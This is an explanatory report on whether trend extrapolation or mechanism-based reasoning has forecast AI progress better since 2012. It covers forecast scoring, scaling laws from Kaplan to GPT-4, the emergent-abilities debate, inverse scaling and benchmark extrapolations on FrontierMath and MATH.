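# Trend extrapolation and mechanism-informed judgment in AI forecasting since 2012: which predicted better, and on what

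## Two ways to forecast AI and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting is the practice of predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it uses one of two methods. One is to extend the past trend of a measured quantity, such as the amount of computation used to build the largest systems. The other is to reason from an account of how the systems work, or of what their progress depends on, to what they will or will not do. The two methods have often led to different predictions, and by December 2026 enough predictions have come due to compare the methods.

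The comparison starts in 2012. That autumn, AlexNet, a deep neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Today's general-purpose AI systems are also neural networks, so the trend extrapolations and causal arguments made since 2012 concern broadly the same kind of system.

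The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a neural network as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, inspired by the brain. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. AlexNet had 60 million such adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses "training compute" for the total over the whole training process.

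A language model is a neural network that learns from text, mainly by guessing the next word or word fragment. Its loss is its average error on these guesses. The error on each guess is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is 0.69 if the model gave the word a 50% probability, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and zero if it gave 100%. Loss is easy to measure, but people mostly want to know whether a model can do things like write a working program or read an X-ray. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A benchmark is useful until it reaches saturation, when the top models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

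Throughout AI forecasting, what is easy to measure differs from what people want to know. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the relationship between loss or benchmark scores and general intelligence as unclear. A forecaster can therefore predict these measures correctly and still be wrong about general intelligence.

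### Telling the methods apart

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending its past curve, without accounting for what causes it. Mechanism-informed judgment means forecasting from a causal account of how AI systems work or what their progress depends on. Many published forecasts do neither, and this report calls them unaided judgment. For example, a researcher asked in a survey for the year in which machines will outperform people at every task might answer "2047" without giving a past trend or a causal account.

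This report classifies a forecast by what would have to be false for it to fail. Predicting that the largest training runs will use a thousand times more compute in five years, because compute has been growing fourfold a year, is trend extrapolation. The forecast fails if growth slows, whatever the cause. A mechanism-informed forecast might say that language models will never plan a route through an unfamiliar building because they only recombine sentences from their training text. That prediction rests on a claim about what training puts into a network. Some forecasts rely on both a trend and a mechanism. The compute-centric models that Sarma and colleagues describe project when available compute will match some anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's capacity. Such a forecast fails if compute growth departs from its trend or if brain-sized compute turns out not to be what matters.

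*Generalizing from One Trend*, a forum essay on bad predictions, cites two famous failures as warnings against extrapolation. Under the rule, both belong at least as much to the record of mechanism-informed judgment. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population kept growing, past the level at which Ehrlich expected disaster, but his causal claim that food production could not keep up was wrong. *Dow 36,000*, published in 1999 shortly before the dot-com bubble burst, forecast a soaring stock market. It presented a rising chart, but based the forecast on the causal claim that investors would come to see shares as safe.

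A causal forecast can also be wrong about either the cause or its effect. For example, the forecast that progress will stall because training text will run out depends on both the text running out and nothing being able to replace it. If the text runs out on schedule but progress continues by another route, the prediction of a stall is wrong even though the claim about text was right. It is fairer to score the two claims separately.

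Extrapolation looks more mechanical than this, but only after someone has chosen the variable, the period and the shape of the curve. If the best model on a hypothetical benchmark scored 20% one year, 50% the next and 80% the year after, a straight line would fit the three points perfectly and predict 110% for the fourth year. An S-shaped (logistic) curve would fit them perfectly too. The odds of a correct answer go from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1, quadrupling each year, so this curve predicts odds of 16:1, or 94%, for the fourth year. Since both curves fit the data equally well, the forecaster chooses the second from knowing that a score cannot exceed 100%.

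The period used to fit the trend matters just as much. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Over five years, fourfold growth compounds to a factor of about 1,000 and sixfold growth to nearly 7,800, so a forecast fitted to a fast period will soon differ widely from one fitted to a slow period.

Researchers who study technology costs plot them against either time or cumulative production. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two are almost impossible to tell apart while production grows exponentially. They diverge when growth in production speeds up or slows down, which is when a forecast would be most useful. AI forecasters can likewise plot a score against time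 or compute, and the two plots would diverge if growth in compute spending sped up or slowed down. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, found that different defensible curve structures can produce materially different cost projections even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

Some trends also continue partly because people work to continue them. Chip makers used Moore's original law, about the number of components on a chip, as a baseline for their shared planning, and Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore himself calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecaster can extend such a trend without a theory of the industry, but whether the trend continues still depends on the industry.

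### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will pass a certain medical exam by the end of next year. If one does, a forecaster who gave 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecaster who gave 50% scores (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. If none does, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. Always answering 50% therefore guarantees 0.25, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is higher than that would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

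Because the gaps are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving the probability they actually believe. Suppose events of some type happen 30% of the time. A forecaster who says 30% every time averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% instead, to look decisive, raises the average to 0.25. Published scores are not always directly comparable, because an older version of the measure adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure and turns 0.81 into 1.62. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the older version was used in a large forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

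A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster has good calibration and good discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always forecasts the long-run average is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

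Many AI forecasts concern a number or a date, and careful forecasters give these as a distribution, summarised by percentiles. If the 10th percentile of a forecast for next year's best score is 40, the median 55 and the 90th percentile 70, the forecaster gives a 10% chance of a result below 40, a 50% chance of one above 55, and a 10% chance of one above 70. A result of 75 would not prove the forecast wrong. Across twenty such questions, about four results should fall outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, two on either side. If fifteen land above the 90th, either the forecaster has been underestimating progress or a single surprise affected all twenty questions. The second possibility is a persistent problem in AI forecasting, because one good year for language models can settle dozens of questions in the same direction.

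A forecast's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. The minimum standard is the no-change baseline, which assumes that a quantity will stay at its latest value. A harder one to beat assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Psychologist Philip Tetlock and journalist Dan Gardner used both in *Superforecasting* (2015), and even the better group of political experts barely beat these baselines, according to a passage reproduced in Life Itself's *notes on tetlock and gardners superforecasting*. When a quantity multiplies every year, the no-change baseline is easy to beat because anyone who expects growth will do better. The recent rate of change is much harder to beat, and assuming it will continue is the simplest form of trend extrapolation. A 2022 tournament compared people's forecasts of AI progress with simple baselines of this sort.

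### Why the record is biased

Many predictions about AI are too vague to score. *Having a Crystal Ball* (2015), the Brooklyn Rail's review of *Superforecasting*, illustrates Tetlock's demand for numbers and deadlines with its own example. It contrasts saying that Donald Trump may remain a viable candidate for longer than expected with giving a 70% chance that he will continue to campaign as a Republican until May 1, 2016. The problem is worst for claims about mechanism. "Neural networks cannot reason" has no date or test, and it could mean a 0% chance or merely "not soon". A judge who supplies the date, test and number afterwards can make the forecaster look foolish or wise, and disputes over the records of well-known sceptics and enthusiasts depend largely on such choices.

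People also remember forecasts selectively. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book that reported Tetlock's study, many of the experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. They also excused their own wrong forecasts as nearly right, but almost none of them did the same for people who had predicted the opposite. Audiences repeat striking hits more than dull misses. The same selection affects trend charts. A chart that stayed straight for ten years is widely shown, while one that bent after two is hard to find, so a list of famous trends will make extrapolation look more accurate than it is.

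Some predictions cannot be scored yet because they have not come due. Artificial general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues define primarily as AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or above, is a one-time event, so no forecasts of it have resolved. They cite an analysis of 95 dated predictions about AI in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The cut-off date also distorts the sample. Among forecasts made in 2016, those that named 2020 are settled and those that named 2050 are not, so the settled ones come disproportionately from people who expected fast progress. Claims that AI will never do something have the reverse problem, because they can be disproved at any time but never confirmed. A tally of them in 2026 will contain failures and open cases but no successes, even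 if some are true. The fair way to score unresolved predictions is to ask what the forecaster expected by now.

### Evidence from outside AI

Forecasters argued about whether formulas or experts predict better long before AlexNet. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of a simple statistical rule. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the rule did as well or better in every case, once they corrected the scoring of one study. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees, the sociologist Burgess used a crude rule that counted how many of 21 favourable factors each man had. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but they predicted failure much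 worse and left a sizable share of the cases undecided. By 1996 the collection had grown to 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the two were about even in 64, and the clinician did better in 8, although the clinicians usually had more information.

That result is about as solid as anything in the social sciences, but it only partly applies to AI. The formulas drew on many similar cases, such as parolees, whereas a line through ten years of benchmark scores draws on AI's single history. Meehl's finding does support writing the rule down and applying it the same way every time.

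In Tetlock's study, some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics over almost twenty years, usually by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes. According to Gardner and Tetlock's summary, the lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Among the experts, "foxes", who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted their own conclusions, sometimes beat the simple algorithms, while "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea in every domain, did clearly worse than random guessing.

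The study scored the experts' probabilities without requiring any reasoning behind them, so it leaves open how well an explicit account of the mechanism would have done. The hedgehogs' results do give some support to the view that reasoning from causes forecasts badly. But Collins points out that people filling in a survey are unlikely to build a model for each question, so many of the answers were probably unaided judgment. Collins also acknowledges that the experts should have had some models to hand for questions in their own field, and they did no better there. Even so, a stated causal argument can be tested premise by premise, unlike a survey answer of "30%". The surveyed experts' bad record does make it less likely that expertise alone yields good forecasts.

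The closest parallel to AI is the cost of energy technology, which also follows measurable curves while experts disagree about the causes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models extended past costs by Wright's law or Moore's law, as if forecasting from various past years. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Yet both methods underestimated progress for five of the six, probably because policy and markets had changed the whole sector. In a statement from CMCC, a research institute involved in the work, titled *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team cautions against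 concluding that models beat experts in most cases, because the technologies were few and correlated and the period was at most ten years.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes later work in which Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were to design and how much customisation each needed, rather than to forecast its cost. They then used past data to turn those ratings into a range of learning rates. In a later check against the real costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual figures. Experts had been poor at forecasting costs directly, but their ratings of the features that drive costs were reliable when combined with a curve fitted to past data.

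## Scaling laws: predicting a model from the compute used to train it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a language model's loss to its size, its training compute and the amount of text it was trained on. Developers rely on these formulas because they can usually afford only one very large training run. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the planned compute budget. This method has predicted loss very well, but it has worked less well for the things people want from a model, such as correct answers and working programs.

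### Fitting the curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training texts ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. The team, most of them at OpenAI, then worked out how low the loss could go for each amount of compute. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the lowest losses lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, and theirs was

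L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11% from any starting point. One petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 2.66 and ten give 2.37, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next from about 7% to about 9%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

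Even this fit took some judgment. Kaplan and colleagues left out single-layer networks because the curve had a visible lump where two-layer networks became the best choice. They also corrected the compute figures because they had grouped the training examples inefficiently, which changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.057 implies a 33% cut in loss, and 0.050 implies a 29% cut.

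Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their compute formula had to fail. They had found that the most efficient way to use more compute was mainly to train larger models, with the amount of text growing slowly. A separate formula gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than was possible with that amount of text. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near the crossing. But the crossing depended on their estimate that text should grow slowly, which turned out to be wrong.

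### Why the advice on model size changed

The 2020 advice was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and text:

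L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word of a text can't be fully predicted. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text.

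With the team's fitted constants (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text added about 0.25. For a model a quarter of the size trained on over four times as much text, those figures would be 0.08 and 0.16. The total loss would fall from 1.99 to 1.94 for about the same compute. The team concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

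They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. The advice came before the result, so this was a true test of it, although it compared only two large models.

The old advice was wrong mainly because of how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Developers usually make the weight adjustments gradually smaller during training, so that they are small by the planned end. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every run, whatever amount of text was being evaluated. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore higher than those of a run planned to end at that point. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimated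 trade-off. Most of the runs were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

Fitting scaling laws to small models requires especially careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With four combinations, they could see no law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They argue that researchers had often blamed small models for failures caused by poor tuning.

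The general finding from 2020 that loss falls smoothly, with diminishing returns, as compute grows has held up, but the advice on how to use the compute has not. An extrapolated loss curve describes what happens if developers keep using the same training recipe, so it can be too pessimistic if a better one exists. Researchers also still disagree about the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, one of which ran from just 0.454 to 0.455. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a different formula that extrapolates better than theirs.

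### Predicting GPT-4 before it was trained

The best-known test of a scaling-law forecast made in advance is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law, plus a constant for unavoidable loss, to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss matched the forecast almost exactly.

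The team also forecast GPT-4's ability to solve HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. The team fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm helps because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is much closer to solving a problem than one that succeeds once in ten thousand, although both would usually fail on a single try.

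The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method needs small models to solve a problem at least occasionally, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast performance on problems that only a much larger model can solve.

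OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. It published no advance forecast of that jump, which mattered far more to lawyers than the model's loss on OpenAI's code. OpenAI wrote in the report that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

Outsiders also could not check much of this test, because OpenAI published its forecasts together with the results and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a more open test. The Marin team, which releases its models publicly, registered a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, based on runs that used 300 times less compute. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

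### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. The worry for safety was that a dangerous ability might appear just as unexpectedly.

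In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. If p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time will often score zero on 20 questions.

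The team tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. Counting wrong digits rather than wrong answers made the improvement on multiplication and addition smooth, and a larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The team also looked at published claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the right option is the model's top choice. The team also made image-processing networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

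Critics replied that a smooth score may measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues this about the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Here the score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives each option, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly before a model has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

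Some jumps persist under smooth measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists modular arithmetic (finding remainders) and some translation tasks among them. So the metric explains many of the claimed cases, but probably not all.

The reply also helps a forecaster less than it first appears to. People who need correct sums care about whole answers, and accuracy on those does improve abruptly. A forecaster could predict the jump only by measuring the success rate on single digits in advance and knowing that the task needed five of them. That is feasible for addition but much harder for a task like finding a flaw in a contract, where nobody knows what the steps are or whether failures on them are independent.

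*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on wrong options. A model that puts 40% probability on the right answer gets the question right if it puts 20% on each of three wrong options, but gets it wrong if it puts 45% on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the probability of the right answer and how the rest is divided among the wrong ones.

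### Trends that reversed

Some abilities got worse as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes after tests on models spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Most were easy for people. In one, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models were more likely to keep using the usual meaning. In another, the model had to finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models tended to finish it the usual way.

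The organisers also had a causal explanation for the trends. Models learn to predict text that people have written, which rewards the wrong behaviour on some tasks. For example, larger models have learned common phrases more thoroughly, so they might be worse at ignoring those phrases when told to. Anyone extrapolating from either the trends or this explanation would have expected even larger models to do worse still.

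On most of the tasks, the decline did not continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance still declined with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. When the team put a single solved example in the prompt, the remaining four stopped declining too. OpenAI found a similar reversal with GPT-4 on a prize-winning task about judging whether a past bet had been wise.

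The Google team suggested that each task might contain an easier, distracting task, such as reciting the famous quotation. Small models would be unable to do either, medium-sized models would do the easier task instead of the intended one, and large models would learn to ignore the distraction. The team called this explanation speculative and did not test it. On several tasks, the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest, so a reversal did not mean that the models had mastered the task.

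These results count against both methods. A fivefold increase in compute reversed trends that had held over a far wider range, so a long, steady trend was not guaranteed to continue. The causal account identified a real weakness, but not the size at which models would overcome it. McKenzie and colleagues accept that trends in small models may not even show the direction of change in larger ones. On one of their tasks, the trend reversed the other way, and models improved at first and then got worse.

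### How closely benchmark scores follow compute

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI measured the typical error of forecasts based on compute. He used results from models of 11 designs to predict the scores of models trained with ten times more compute. For the average score across a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, the forecasts were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks, they were off by 18, so a forecast of 50% would typically be compatible with a score anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Averages are easier to predict because a sudden gain on one task partly offsets a disappointing result on another.

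In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that scores on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, reversed or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On one commonsense test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which had used many of the same texts with a different number of answer options. The criterion may be somewhat strict, since it counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular even though a more flexible curve might fit it.

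A team at Apple reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They related the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute, skipping the intermediate step of predicting loss, where errors can build up. They tested the formula on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it. Across 12 benchmarks, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on grade-school mathematics problems.

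The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and the ratio of text to model size fixed, left out runs that scored close to chance, and extrapolated less than tenfold. A developer planning its next model can often meet those conditions, but outsiders comparing models from many companies can't, so they can probably expect errors closer to the larger ones Owen found.

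Dropping the assumption that one simple curve shape fits every task also improves predictions. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the past score curves of publicly available models to predict how other curves would continue. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. The network used no theory of why any task improves, so this is a success for pure extrapolation.

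Developers also keep getting better results from a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models after post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text. For each amount of compute used in initial training, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, then checked whether that limit held for newer models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding it.

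That test barely penalizes a limit set far too high. If every newer model scores below the limit, the share is 100%, which misses the target by only two points. The test also compares old and new models only over amounts of compute that both groups covered, so it shows whether the relationship lasted but not whether it extends to larger amounts of compute. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed its target by 2.2 points on average, and a flat limit that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The mathematics result is the most informative. Before post-training, models were already close to the limit on a test of knowledge but far below it on mathematics, so post-training had much more to add to mathematics scores. A forecast from initial compute alone would have been too low for mathematics, for a reason that someone following training methods could have seen.

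Loss can be a misleading guide to ability when developers change the training text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same text and with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This may not hold for models trained on different texts. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that which of two training texts was better could depend on the text researchers used to measure the loss.

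### Trend or mechanism

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would later find a theory that explained the formulas, as physicists did for gases. By that comparison, a scaling law is a trend, and a forecast from it fails if the curve bends for any reason.

A scaling law is still better founded than a line through ten years of benchmark scores. Researchers chose the compute for each small model and kept most other things the same, so the fitted curve shows the effect of more compute under that recipe. A chart of scores against calendar time mixes the effects of compute, better methods, spending and other factors. In that limited sense, a scaling law rests on an experimentally supported causal claim that more compute lowers loss. It does not explain why the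 loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute rather than 5% or 20%.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets out two kinds of explanation that theorists have proposed for why loss falls as a power law. The more common kind is based on the training data. Language has a few very frequent patterns and a great many rare ones. If a model learns the frequent ones first, each further gain comes from a rarer pattern, and the loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on the text. The newer explanation is that power laws come from general features of how networks learn, so different text would shift the curve up or down without changing its exponent.

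It matters to forecasters which view is right, because developers regularly change their training text. If the first view holds, a curve fitted to web pages may have the wrong slope for a model trained mostly on code. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) provide the best support so far for the first view in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance, and how much easier the next word is to guess when more of the preceding text is available. From these two measurements alone, they calculated how fast loss should fall with more text, and their prediction closely matched real training runs. However, the runs used fairly small models and only two collections of text, and the theory covers only training limited by the amount of text. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries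 to Concentrate* (2026) develops the second view but still describes the origin of the power laws as a matter of debate.

The successful loss forecasts therefore owed little to these theories. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss three years before Cagnetta and colleagues published their theory. But the forecasters needed to know a good deal about training, such as when to reduce the size of the weight adjustments and how many settings to try. Without that knowledge, they would have found the wrong curve or none at all.

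A scaling law also gives no dates, so a forecaster who wants to know the loss of the best model in a given year has to forecast how much compute developers will use by then. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, as Sarma and colleagues estimate it has since 2010, an exponent of 0.05 implies that loss will fall by about 7 to 9% a year. This rate will hold only while developers can find enough money, chips and training text.

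## Extending benchmark scores over time

A forecaster who wants to predict a date can plot benchmark scores against time instead of compute, without knowing how much each cause of progress contributes.

### From past scores to a forecast

The usual first step is to keep only the record-setters, meaning models that scored higher than every model before them. Otherwise small, cheap models would drag the curve down. The next step is to transform the score, because it can't pass 100%. A common choice is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The forecaster fits a straight line to that:

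ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Here p is the share of tasks solved, t is the date, and a and b are the fitted constants. The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

Converting benchmark scores to log-odds before extending a trend can change the forecast a great deal. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best models solved about 2% of them at launch, according to Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 24.8% by September 2025. A straight line through the two scores gives 48% for July 2026, ten months later. A straight line through their log-odds, −3.89 and −1.11, gives 1.67, or 84%.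 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released at about that time, scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The log-odds line was accurate partly by luck. A launch score of 1% would have produced a forecast of 92%, and a launch score of 3% would have produced 78%, although those two scores differ by only six answers on a test of 300 problems. Forecasters also have to decide which results to count. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for an early version of its o3 model, using its own set-up, but Epoch AI later got only about 10% from the version that OpenAI released.

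### The MATH benchmark

Extrapolation failed badly on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) extended a trend in model size rather than time. A model with 0.1 billion parameters solved 5.4% of the problems, and one with 1.5 billion solved 6.9%. Assuming that each tenfold increase in size would add the same number of percentage points, the paper estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which it called impractical.

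Increasing the parameter count fifteenfold raised the score by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10^35. Fitting a line to the log-odds of the same two scores instead gives about 10^19 parameters. Sampling error on the 5,000 test problems could by itself change the exponent in the first estimate by ten.

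In June 2022, fifteen months after the MATH paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reported that Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on the benchmark. A version with 62 billion parameters scored 43.4%. The jump from earlier scores also surprised human forecasters.

Model size explains little of Minerva's improvement on MATH. Extending the straight-line trend from 2021 gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, the general model Google used to build Minerva, scored 8.8% at that size. The comparison is loose because Hendrycks and colleagues had trained their models on MATH's practice problems, while PaLM saw only four worked examples. Google then trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas, which raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model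 solve each problem 64 times and taking its most common answer raised it to 50.3%. With the mathematical training, even a version with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, well above the original PaLM, which was over 60 times its size.

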